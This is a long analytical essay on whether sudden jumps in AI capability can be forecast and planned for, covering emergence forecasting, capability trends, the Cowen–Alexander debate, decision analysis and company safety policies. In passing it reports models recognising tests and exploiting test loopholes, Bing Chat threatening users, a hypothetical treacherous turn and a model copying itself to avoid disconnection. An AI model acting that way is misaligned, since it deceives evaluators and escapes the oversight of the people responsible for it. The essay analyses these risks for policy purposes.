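Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to forecast when some skills will appear. It works as follows:

1. Take small models that still score at chance on a task.
2. Give them extra training on examples of the task, a process called fine-tuning. This makes the skill appear in weaker models than it otherwise would.
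3. Repeat this with different numbers of examples, and record how good the original model has to be in each case for the skill to appear.
4. Extrapolate to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, to estimate when the skill will appear without fine-tuning.

The fitted curve is *E* = *k*(log *D*)ᵅ + *C*, where *E* is the loss at which the skill appears, *D* is the number of examples, and *k*, α and *C* are constants fitted to the results. On four standard tests, the curve could in some cases predict the appearance of a skill from models trained with a quarter of the compute needed for it to appear. If compute grows fourfold a year, that is about a year's warning.

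The method needs examples of the skill, so it can't find one that nobody has thought of. Snell and colleagues tested it mainly on skills that larger models already had. That was the only way to check the predictions quickly, but predicting a skill that some model already has is easier than predicting one nobody has seen.

Another approach is to look inside a model during training. Small networks that learn a kind of arithmetic can score near chance on new problems for a long time and then suddenly generalise, even though the mechanism that lets them do so has been developing gradually. In principle, a developer could watch the mechanism instead of the score. But Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence for such early warnings is retrospective. Researchers usually study the finished model, work out which internal change mattered, and then go back through copies saved during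 training to find when it began.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, forecast when small transformers would learn a skill. Howe first trained 30 models that differed only in their random seeds, and tracked when each learned to copy a pattern from earlier in the text. A particular attention head formed first, typically 975 training steps before the skill appeared. Howe then fixed a rule for forecasting a 300-step window in which the skill would appear, and only afterwards trained new models to test it. The skill appeared inside the window in all ten models with a wider design, and in nine of the ten that learned a different artificial language.

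The rule failed in another language, where the same attention head was useful for something else. The head formed in all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning the skill, so the rule produced ten false alarms. Requiring a second signal eliminated the false alarms. A developer who watches for only one internal sign of a skill such as deception could be misled in the same way.

The alarm also came late, typically about 84% of the way to the skill across 80 runs. If that held for a skill that appears after 60 days of training, the alarm would sound on about day 51. That would leave nine days, which is enough time to pause the training but probably not to develop a new safeguard. Howe claims success only for small models and for skills whose internal precursors researchers already know.

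### 2025: faster progress without a very large jump

None of these experiments involved the most capable models of their time. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt examined the most capable models then available in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He relied mainly on a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. That length had historically doubled about every 210 days, but it doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025.

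Greenblatt had thought much larger training runs might bring models to eight-hour tasks by then. Several companies did very large runs, but he saw no very large jumps. He thought the faster doubling might even have come from a single bump with OpenAI's o3 model, and that progress since then had been closer to the old rate. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. A commenter objected that he was reading too much into GPT-5, since OpenAI might have been trying to build a cheap model rather than the best one it could.

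If the length of task AI can complete doubles every 135 days, it grows about 6.5-fold in a year. At the old rate of one doubling every 210 days, that growth would take nearly 19 months, so a year at the new pace puts AI about seven months ahead of trend. Even the ten-year jump that AI Impacts calls moderate would require a sudden gain of about 170,000-fold at the old rate, enough to take a model from one-hour tasks to tasks of about 85 working years. AI could transform most of the economy without a jump that large, so the ten-year standard is a poor test of whether people will have time to react.

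### How one developer's model jumped in 2026

A much larger jump appeared in October 2026, in the hacking skills of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and a version of its successor, K3.1 Pro, solved 90.5%. Moonshot publishes the weights of its models, the trained parameters that let anyone run and modify them. To limit misuse, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of the version it released, which solved 81% of the tasks.

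All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates this gain but doesn't fully account for it. If each task takes ten independent steps, the success rate per step rose from about 90% to 99%, so mistakes became roughly ten times rarer. The released version still made about a fifth as many mistakes as K3. Removing the dangerous material therefore reversed only a small part of the jump, probably because much of the skill came from getting better at programming in general.

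Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the new model is K3 with much more computing spent on its later training, and that each increase in computing brought "stable, predictable returns". On one of Moonshot's own tests of long programming tasks, the score rose only from about 56% to 61%. The predictable gain in training therefore went along with a modest improvement in this skill and a huge one in another.

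For the field as a whole, this was mostly catching up. Moonshot reported that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, about five points below the unfiltered version, and that the released model was still behind the best closed ones. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) had reported in August that another Chinese company, Z.ai, was delaying releasing its model's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

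Moonshot had also started well behind. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on a set of hacking problems. The model scored 40%, compared with 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. The trade publication TechInformed reported that in a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 on average and the leading American models to step 28.5.

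Developers behind the leaders can jump like this because others have already shown what works. They may also be able to train on a leading model's answers, which is called distillation. According to the news site The Decoder, a White House adviser accused Moonshot of doing this with an Anthropic model when it built K3.

A jump by a follower is easier to foresee than one by a leader, because people can watch the leader. The Decoder also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. By that estimate, defenders have about four to seven months between a closed model becoming able to carry out some kind of attack and anyone being able to download a model that can do the same. That warning time (*W*) is usable, but too short for a hospital that needs a year to replace its vulnerable software. No one can recall an open model after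 people have downloaded it.

The leading developers have nobody ahead of them to provide the same kind of warning. Moonshot's comparisons are weak evidence that no publicly available model had leapt far ahead by October 2026. On a test of AI programming agents, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%, K3.1 Pro 65.7% and GPT-6 Astra 58.2%. A large jump by one company should have left a wider gap on this test, but the scores would also be close if all three companies had jumped at about the same time. Finding out whether a leading model of 2026 broke its trend requires comparing it with its predecessors, as Greenblatt did for 2025, and even that would miss unreleased models.

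## 2023: whether an unknown path makes planning futile

All of these forecasting methods require someone to know beforehand which skill to look for. In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that, beyond the short term, nobody can know what AI will do to the world. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), an essay on the blog Marginal Revolution, he reasoned like this:

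1. When printing began, nobody had any real idea what it would bring, and the same was true of fossil fuels. People can predict the short-term effects of such technologies, though imperfectly, but not the later ones.
2. AI is a technology of this kind.
3. So any specific story about its later effects is unlikely to come true, including the story in which it kills everyone.
4. The stable period that most living Americans have known is ending anyway, so nobody can choose to keep things as they are.
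5. AI offers immense benefits, and if the United States waits, China may lead instead.
6. So "we should take the plunge".

Robin Hanson made a similar comparison with the year 1000, and Arvind Narayanan later made one with the 1760s. Cowen argued from our ignorance of the future, but he didn't think AI was far away. He expected great upheaval fairly soon, and when he called extinction a "distant possibility" he meant that it was improbable.

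The fourth step is a good reply to people who compare AI with a safe world in which nothing changes. Cowen imagined someone asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land, and answered that staying on the ground is not an option. That is a reason to doubt that a pause would make people safe, but not a reason to go unprepared. He also rightly observed that it is easier to describe how everything ends than how a complicated new society would hold together, so people who spend years imagining the future may become gloomier without having learned anything.

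The fifth step is harder to defend because it conflicts with the first. Cowen expected the good effects of AI to outweigh the bad ones considerably. His evidence was that fire and printing had been worth having, even though printing also spread the writings of Hitler and Lenin. But if nobody can foresee the later effects of AI, that includes whether they will be good on balance. The historical record is also a biased sample, because an invention that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it.

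Cowen thought some preparation was worthwhile. He supported work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and had paid for some of it. He was more worried about government control. According to EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he thought people who feared AI were too willing to reduce freedom and give the state more power because of a risk that was far from certain.

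### Alexander's starship

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy in the title is to go from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine". His own argument is roughly this:

1. If nobody knows how AI will turn out, nobody knows that it will turn out well.
2. So anyone who thinks the danger is small needs some other reason, such as how often similar things have gone wrong.
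3. People don't agree on which things are similar, and Cowen gave no argument for one comparison over another.
4. So Cowen had not shown that the danger is small.

To test the reasoning, Alexander imagined astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what it would do, but few people would conclude that it was harmless.

Alexander argued that two plausible comparisons can put the chance of AI wiping out humanity close to 0% or close to 100%. Major inventions have never wiped out humanity, which suggests that AI probably won't either. But by his count, a more intelligent human species has replaced an earlier one about a dozen times, and the earlier species died out each time. Nobody knows whether the newcomers were always to blame, but his argument only requires the comparison to be plausible.

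Someone else might list 100 things the aliens could want, such as studying humans or buying uranium, and give each a 1% chance. But then anyone could lower the estimated danger by thinking of more harmless motives. Alexander also rejected the idea that an unproven danger has no probability. He recalled that early in the coronavirus pandemic, doctors found no studies of whether the virus spread between people and told the public there was no evidence it did.

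Alexander was a little unfair to Cowen, who had predicted a great deal of harm and never said that everything would be fine. Alexander's own rule for complete ignorance, that a statement about which people know nothing should get a probability of 50%, doesn't work either. Suppose a box contains one ball of an unknown colour. By this rule, red, blue and green each have a 50% chance, which adds up to 150%. Alexander had found the same problem in the list of alien motives, where the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. His estimate that AI had a 33% chance of causing human extinction was a judgement he had reached after much thought, and he didn't derive it in the essay.

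He was right that ignorance doesn't make a danger small. But someone could accept his 33% figure and still think preparing is pointless, because nobody knows what would help.

### When is preparing worth it?

An invented example separates the probability of a sudden change from the value of preparing for it. Suppose AI will follow either a gradual path or a sudden one, and a government has to decide now whether to prepare. The numbers are losses, in whatever units the government cares about:

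| | Gradual path | Sudden path |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 |
| Prepare | 1 | 61 |

Preparing adds 1 unit of loss on either path. On the sudden path, it also prevents 40 of the 100 units of harm, so the total loss is 61 units.

If *p* is the probability of the sudden path, waiting loses 100*p* on average. Preparing loses 1 × (1 − *p*) + 61*p*, or 1 + 60*p*. So preparing is better when 40*p* is more than 1, or when the sudden path is more than 2.5% likely.

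If people understand the sudden path so badly that their preparations prevent only half a unit of harm, preparing loses 100.5 on that path. Preparing is then worse than waiting on either path, so waiting is the better choice however likely the sudden path is.

In general, the sudden path has to be more likely than the cost of preparing divided by the harm that preparing prevents. With a cost of 1, the results are:

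| Harm prevented on the sudden path | Preparing is better if the sudden path is |
|---|---|
| 40 | more than 2.5% likely |
| 10 | more than 10% likely |
| 2 | more than 50% likely |
| 0.5 | never |

Whether planning is futile depends on how likely a jump is and on whether the plan would work. Someone who thinks a jump has a 5% chance but expects the plan to work can have better reason to prepare than someone who thinks it has a 90% chance but expects the plan to fail.

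Preparations can be worthwhile even when we don't know whether they will work. Concluding that nothing will help because we don't know what would is Alexander's fallacy in reverse. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the preparations prevent 40 units and a 90% chance that they prevent only half a unit. On average they prevent 4.45 units, so they are worthwhile if the sudden path is more than about 22% likely.

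### Collingridge's dilemma

The problem of having to act before understanding a technology is much older than the dispute about AI. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British researcher who studied how societies control technology, described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) explains that people can still steer a technology in its early stages, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they can see the effects, control has become "costly and slow". By then, companies have built factories and customers have arranged their lives around the product.

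Hanson's case for waiting relies on the first half of the Collingridge dilemma and mostly leaves out the second. Collingridge himself thought control was still possible, and he recommended keeping several options open and preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost". When people can't estimate this cost beforehand, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, to limit the loss if the decision turns out to be wrong.

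The release of an AI model's weights is a good example, because a company can't recall them once they are published. Publication can still be right, since other researchers benefit from it, but its permanence is a reason to be surer beforehand. Collingridge would probably have worried about data centres too, because he thought technologies were hard to correct if they came in large units, took a long time to build, and needed a lot of capital and specialised infrastructure. He also saw that competition can make people less flexible, because rivals put their effort into the same approach instead of exploring others.

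His advice works best when people notice mistakes while they can still fix them. If a technology goes from harmless to disastrous in a week, a decision that takes a month to reverse cannot be reversed in time.

How bad is the dilemma in practice? Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, looked back over several decades of environmental and safety regulation. He concluded that experience refutes the extreme version, in which control always comes either too early or too late. Regulators did well in three kinds of case:

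- The technology was new, but it did harm in a familiar way. Even a completely new factory process gives off chemicals that scientists already understand.
- Nobody could calculate the risk well, but engineers could build in several layers of protection. Parson's examples are civil aviation and, more controversially, nuclear power.
- The risk came from research, which funding agencies can stop. In the 1970s biologists paused some of the first experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, assessed the danger, and resumed under tighter laboratory rules.

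Parson admitted that people may just have been lucky in the last kind of case. He also pointed out that regulation usually lags behind. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before making manufacturers clean them up. This can count as success only if the environment doesn't collapse suddenly in the meantime. So the record is much less encouraging about cliffs than about gradual harm.

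AI fits Parson's first group in some respects. An AI has to get through a hospital's defences to break into its computers, and people can strengthen those defences without knowing how the AI works. In other respects AI is one of the hard cases. Parson put it among technologies whose names cover so many activities that a rule aimed at the name will probably catch the wrong ones. Legislators had the same problem with clumsy bans on cloning and stem-cell research, which small scientific advances were enough to get round.

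### Evidence that arrives late

Governments have taken up this problem as the "evidence dilemma", which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) set out for policymakers. Yoshua Bengio chaired the 96 experts who wrote the report after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. If governments act on limited evidence, their measures may be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, they may be unprepared. A sudden leap in capability during that wait could even make it impossible to reduce the risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adopted the same framing five months later.

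The experts finished writing the review on 5 December 2024. Before its publication in January, OpenAI announced early results from its o3 model, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning. Bengio added a note saying that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought this was out of reach.

In the next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put more emphasis on how slowly evidence about harm appears. The dilemma therefore applies to gradual progress too, because people need time to collect and assess evidence while the systems keep changing. They also warned that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work or even do harm.

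Waiting may not bring better evidence, either. Bengio and colleagues report that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A clean test result from a later model could therefore be less informative than one from an earlier model.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) adds that companies have reasons not to produce the evidence. Early in 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat became aggressive and threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers also advise companies to be careful about writing down the dangers of their products, since the documents may end up in court. This seriously weakens the argument from ignorance, which assumes that the route will become clear if people wait, because it may become clear only to the companies.

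A good safety record can also be misleading. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it. If each launch had a 10% chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would still happen 39% of the time.

### Driving in fog

Bengio's image of a foggy mountain road fits this uncertainty better than a cliff seen from far away. Lowey (2024), in *AI development is like speeding in a car*, reports that Bengio used the image at a conference in Montreal. Bengio said there was not enough scientific evidence to tell whether the road ahead was straight or turned sharply beside a precipice.

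People can try to lengthen the warning time *W* or shorten the lead time *L* without knowing where the danger is. If a car in fog needs 80 metres to stop and its headlights reach only 50, the driver will see the edge and still go over it. The driver can get brighter headlights or slow down without having a map. Cowen's point still applies, though, because there are other drivers on the road, and a careful one may only fall behind.

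In 2025, Bengio returned to the metaphor and proposed both headlights and guardrails, in the form of a system he calls Scientist AI. It would be built to identify true explanations and predictions, rather than to imitate or please people. Before another AI system took an action, Scientist AI would estimate the risk and block the action if it was too dangerous. Developers wouldn't need to know in advance which dangerous action the other system would try, but they would have to send its actions through Scientist AI, which would have to understand them.

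Bengio wanted to start straight away partly because, as he argued in a statement to the US Senate, companies might build human-level AI soon and solutions would take time to develop and put in place. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that by January 2026 he had become more optimistic and said his new research had changed his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin". His confidence in his own project is weak evidence that it will work, but he at least had not found early research futile.

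### Plans for one path and plans for many

The value of a plan depends largely on how many possible paths it would be useful on. A rule that requires safety tests only for the largest language models would miss any other kind of dangerous system. A scheme to retrain lorry drivers by 2035 assumes that AI will take over jobs in a particular order and at a particular speed.

Other measures are less sensitive to the route:

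- **Measurement.** A public agency that can test the best models will notice many kinds of change sooner, whether they are gradual or sudden.
- **Security.** Better protection for model weights makes theft harder whatever the model can do, and better protection for hospitals and power grids works against human attackers too.
- **Emergency powers.** A law could let a named official order a company to disconnect a model within hours, and require a court to review the order within days. Without such a law, legislators would have to write one during the emergency.
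- **Trained staff.** People who understand AI systems can move to a new problem when the old one turns out not to matter.

None of these would be enough by itself. Measurement fails if the agency tests for the wrong things. An order to disconnect a model does little if the model has already copied itself elsewhere. Emergency powers can also be abused, which was part of Cowen's concern.

Many of these measures are worth having even if nothing sudden happens. If a hospital's security spending prevents more in losses from ordinary cybercrime than it costs, the spending makes sense however unlikely a jump is.

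Measurement can also be a cheap first step. In the earlier example, where preparing costs 1 and prevents a loss of 40, suppose that testing costs 0.2, never raises a false alarm, and on half of all sudden paths gives enough warning for the government to prepare as effectively as if it had started at once. The best choice is then to do nothing if the chance of a sudden path is below about 1%, to test and wait if it is between about 1% and 3.9%, and to prepare immediately if it is higher. So even someone who thinks a jump is very unlikely may have reason to pay for testing.

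A measure that is useful on many paths is different from one that is merely abstract, as MIRI's little-used theoretical research was.

Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction for regulation. "Substantive" rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and "process" rules limit how they do it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these help people identify the risks.

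They list 15 such measures, including registering the most advanced models, reporting serious incidents, documenting how to shut systems down and protecting employees who report violations. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had at least partly adopted all but one, while the UK had only an AI safety institute. Some of the people they criticise agree with them more than the argument suggests. A group of 17 researchers who had asked for strong evidence before "highly committal" policy had also called for a registry and incident reports.

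### What early rules can cost

The best objection to preparing early is that a bad rule can be worse than none. A company that has spent millions on complying with a useless test may lobby to keep it, because the expense keeps out smaller rivals. Officials may also treat a passed test as proof of safety and stop looking for risks.

In the earlier example, suppose the rule is equally likely to prevent 40 units of harm on the sudden path or to add 30. It then prevents five units on that path on average, so the sudden path has to be more than 20% likely, rather than 2.5%, for the rule to be worth adopting. If the rule is more likely to do harm than good, it may never be worth adopting.

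Casper and colleagues argue that process rules carry much less of this risk. If a government uses an outdated threshold to decide which models companies must register, some companies do unnecessary paperwork. If it uses the same threshold to ban models, it may block useful ones and let dangerous ones through. That is true, but the paperwork still takes up the time of the few people who understand safety.

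Early rules can also use up political support. Legislators who have passed one AI law may feel they have dealt with the subject, and if the predicted danger doesn't appear, voters may not listen the next time. Hanson had the same worry about early warnings. The environmental cases Parson studied are somewhat reassuring. People who wanted controls often failed once or twice and succeeded later, once the harm had grown and engineers had shown they could reduce it at a moderate cost. But that took time, and people who expect a sudden change in AI doubt there will be another chance after early failures.

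Parson proposed that governments should be willing to act under deeper uncertainty, but with rules that regulators can tighten, loosen or redirect as they learn more. He admitted that this would move some power from elected legislatures to technical experts. It would also let companies keep arguing for looser rules, and their case would seem stronger if a few quiet years came before a sudden change.

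## 2025 and 2026: company safety plans that depend on gradual progress

Parson wanted governments to act early and adjust their rules as they learned more. By 2025 the largest AI companies were planning their safety work in much the same way. They would test or release one model, learn from what went wrong, and improve their safeguards before the next, which works only if the next model isn't too different.

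OpenAI explained its reasoning in early 2025 in a statement called *How we think about safety and alignment*. It had once thought of AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If progress happens that way, developers can learn little about the dangerous system from today's systems, and they can only practice by treating weak systems as if they were powerful. OpenAI said this was why it initially withheld GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It now expected the first AGI to be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In that case, developers can make the next system safer by learning from how people use the current one, an approach OpenAI calls "iterative deployment". It added that it might be wrong about how progress would unfold.

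Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the GPT-2 release, disputed this history. According to Fortune (2025), he said the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had published the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one. If he is right, a developer can be cautious with a weak model without expecting a sudden jump.

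MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* criticizes OpenAI for never making clear what it meant by "continuous". This is a serious gap because even a three-month takeoff could be continuous, and a company that plans to learn from each model needs time to do so.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a case in which the approach worked. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. People caught these failures because they were visible and small enough to recover from. A model waiting to make Bostrom's "treacherous turn" would not have shown such failures beforehand.

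### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

OpenAI's statement contains little evidence that progress is continuous. Google DeepMind gave much more about a month later in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Its plan relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that AI's general capabilities will rise fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power, data and research effort. The plan does not assume that capabilities will rise smoothly over time. Suppose capability rises by one point whenever total research effort doubles. If AI cuts the doubling time from a year to a month, capability rises twelve times as fast, but each doubling still adds only one point.

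The company needs the assumption because it prepares only for capabilities it can foresee over the next few rounds of scaling. It leaves the new risks of superintelligence, for example, until there is more evidence about how such a system would arise. So the plan includes a limited form of the argument for waiting, and the case for continuity is meant to show that the wait is safe:

1. Large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are trying hard to improve.
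2. AI's general capabilities have not tended to jump when developers scaled up their models in the usual way.
3. Individual skills sometimes jump, but almost never from chance to over 90% in one round of scaling.
4. The specific reasons people have given to expect jumps in future are weak.

The argument for the first claim is that researchers in a crowded field divide the work into many smaller problems. If all of these need solving, the unsolved ones limit overall progress. If progress on one can substitute for progress on another, surprises tend to average out. For example, if 100 research teams contribute equally and one suddenly doubles its contribution, the total rises by 1%. Google DeepMind supports this argument with the base rate from AI Impacts. But surprises average out only if they are fairly independent, and a better network design can improve a model at almost everything at once.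 The company accepts that a new training method could cause such a jump, though it thinks this is unlikely.

For general capabilities, it cites studies that predicted the scores of large models from smaller ones. In one, forecasts of the average score on broad tests were off by up to 20 percentage points when extrapolated over a tenfold increase in computing. Another predicted a large model's average error rate on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing.

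These results are decent evidence against a sudden jump in all capabilities at once. They are weaker evidence against a jump in a single dangerous skill, because it would barely change the average score. A model that goes from zero to a perfect score on one of 200 tasks raises its average by only half a percentage point.

Google DeepMind therefore looked separately at individual tasks and found that scores jumped by no more than 50 percentage points in most of the reported cases of emergence. The few larger jumps included GPT-3's on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4's on a test of whether a bet had been sensible, regardless of its outcome. Both jumps followed a roughly tenfold increase in training compute, so models of intermediate size might have shown a more gradual rise.

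The plan can tolerate some surprises, provided that they are not too large, too frequent or too general. A model that suddenly becomes good at one thing will probably still be held back by what it does badly. Moonshot's Kimi models are a harder case for the plan than the models Google DeepMind had in 2025. The unfiltered K3.1 Pro scored 57 points higher than K3 on exploiting software flaws. That jump was narrow and didn't start from zero, so it arguably stays within the plan's limits, but attackers may not need a model that is good at much else.

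Capabilities could also jump without anyone training a new model, if users discover a technique that makes an existing model much more capable, such as a better program for feeding it tasks and tools. Google DeepMind calls this "potentially destabilizing" because the new abilities would spread quickly without any safety testing.

### Threshold effects, and what happens if the assumption fails

Google DeepMind considers threshold effects the most convincing reason to expect future jumps. A model might suddenly gain many abilities once its reasoning becomes coherent enough. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning, is a precedent because it helps only models above a certain size. The company responds that average scores with this kind of prompting still rise smoothly as models grow, and that other technologies also have thresholds but rarely make large jumps.

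The first reply is good evidence about chain-of-thought prompting. The second is weaker, because it relies again on the historical base rate, which comes almost entirely from technologies that can't improve themselves.

The company's response would depend on how its assumptions proved wrong. If present methods stopped producing better AI, much of the safety work would be unnecessary, but this would do little harm. If a different approach replaced them, the company would have to rethink many of its plans from the beginning. If capabilities became less predictable, it would need wider safety margins. Emergency efforts could deal with an occasional surprise, but they are too expensive to rely on, and with no predictability at all, adequate protection would cost more than anyone could afford. The company thinks it would very likely have missed some major problem if AI went in one step from a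 chatbot to a system that could replace all human work.

The plan also treats self-accelerating AI research as a serious possibility. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, progress accelerates only if software efficiency doubles more than once for each doubling of total research effort. The plan cites an estimate of 0.83 doublings for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, and less certain estimates for other fields that are mostly above 1. This evidence doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate.

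Google DeepMind's answer is to have AI speed up safety research as well. This helps only if safety research speeds up about as much as capability research. Suppose a safeguard needs 12 months of work and the danger is 20 months away. If AI makes capability research ten times as fast and safety research three times as fast, the safeguard takes four months, but the danger arrives in two. AI may also do little to speed up steps outside research, such as a hospital's purchasing or a vote in parliament.

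### Anthropic's if-then commitments

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took a different approach to the same uncertainty by making if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated precaution if a model turns out to have a stated capability. The company's chief executive gave the reason in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), saying that the general trend of improvement was predictable but that it was very hard to predict when a model would gain a particular skill. If-then commitments don't require that prediction, but the company does have to notice the skill in time.

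Anthropic made these promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. One capability threshold was for models that could significantly help people with only basic technical training make biological weapons. If a model reached that threshold, the company had to better protect its weights against theft and make the model harder to misuse.

A model can also become more capable after testing through extra training or better tools. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* therefore allowed the company to keep its ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. It called for a new full assessment when effective compute had grown fourfold, or when six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods had built up.

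Whether a margin is wide enough depends on the pace of progress. If the pace doubles, a six-month gap between tests covers as much progress as a year did before. Suppose a test finds that a company's best model is nine months of progress, at the old rate, short of a dangerous level:

| Pace compared with the old rate | Old-rate progress in a six-month gap | Time until the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
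| Same | 6 months | 9 months |
| 1.5 times | 9 months | 6 months |
| Twice | 12 months | 4.5 months |
| Four times | 24 months | 10 weeks |

At the old pace, the company tests again three months before its model reaches the dangerous level. At twice that pace, the model reaches that level six weeks before the next test. If the pace rises from two to four times the old one during the six months between tests, the model makes about as much progress in that time as it would have made in a year and a half at the old pace.

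A rule based on effective compute works better here than one based on dates, because faster progress brings the fourfold increase sooner. But testers then have to work faster too.

Anthropic published two reports in 2026 assessing the dangers of its models, one in February and one in August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the second covered February to July, and the company's best task-based tests of research ability had "saturated". Models scored so well that the tests could hardly measure further improvement, even if they were run more often.

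### From a promise to pause to a list of goals

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy a model that had passed a threshold unless the required safeguards were in place. That could have meant pausing while competitors carried on. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed this unilateral commitment.

The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company still promises that if AI starts to automate AI research, it will pursue the relevant goals in a public "Frontier Safety Roadmap", which includes ambitious research on security.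 Anthropic says that missing its goals would "reflect poorly" on the company.

There is a reasonable argument for the change. If a company with a three-month lead pauses for six months, a rival ends up three months ahead, and that rival may be less careful. But if every company reasons this way, a threshold can provide a warning in time and still not slow anyone down. The *W* in the earlier comparison helps only if people use it to prepare.

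Companies can also change their thresholds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, he expected its developer to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expected developers to act if a model was obviously dangerous but hadn't technically crossed a threshold. If so, the policy would guide the company's judgement more than limit it.

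### Defining "dramatically accelerated" progress

The threshold for automated research matters most to the dispute about cliffs, because it is meant to give an early warning of recursive self-improvement. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic described AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the overall rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified the definition in its notes on version 3.1, and the policy now refers to overall progress.

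The difference is large because researchers still have to wait for experiments. If a project takes five days of programming and five days of waiting, an AI that makes the programmers twice as productive speeds it up by only a third.

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is "dramatically accelerated" progress, which has two main conditions, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*:

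- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- It is plausible that AI's automation of research is responsible, and not just more computing power or other inputs.

Zinner adds that AI needs to account for only a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration if it continues.

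The words "or expects" matter because test scores reflect faster research only after it has produced a better model, so a company that waits for them will respond late. A forecast can give earlier warning, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a score.

### METR's review and Anthropic's position

METR, whose measurements of task length Greenblatt had used, reviewed the parts of both 2026 risk reports that dealt with automated research. In its review of the February report (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

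METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, addressed this possibility. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which also read the private version of the report, calculated from its figures that one indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic privately thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

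This was not an accusation that Anthropic had clearly broken its policy, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not crossed the threshold by July. But the difference between 1.97 and 2 is only 11 days of progress per year at the old rate. Nobody can measure the pace that precisely, so a company that treats such a threshold as exact can easily cross it without knowing.

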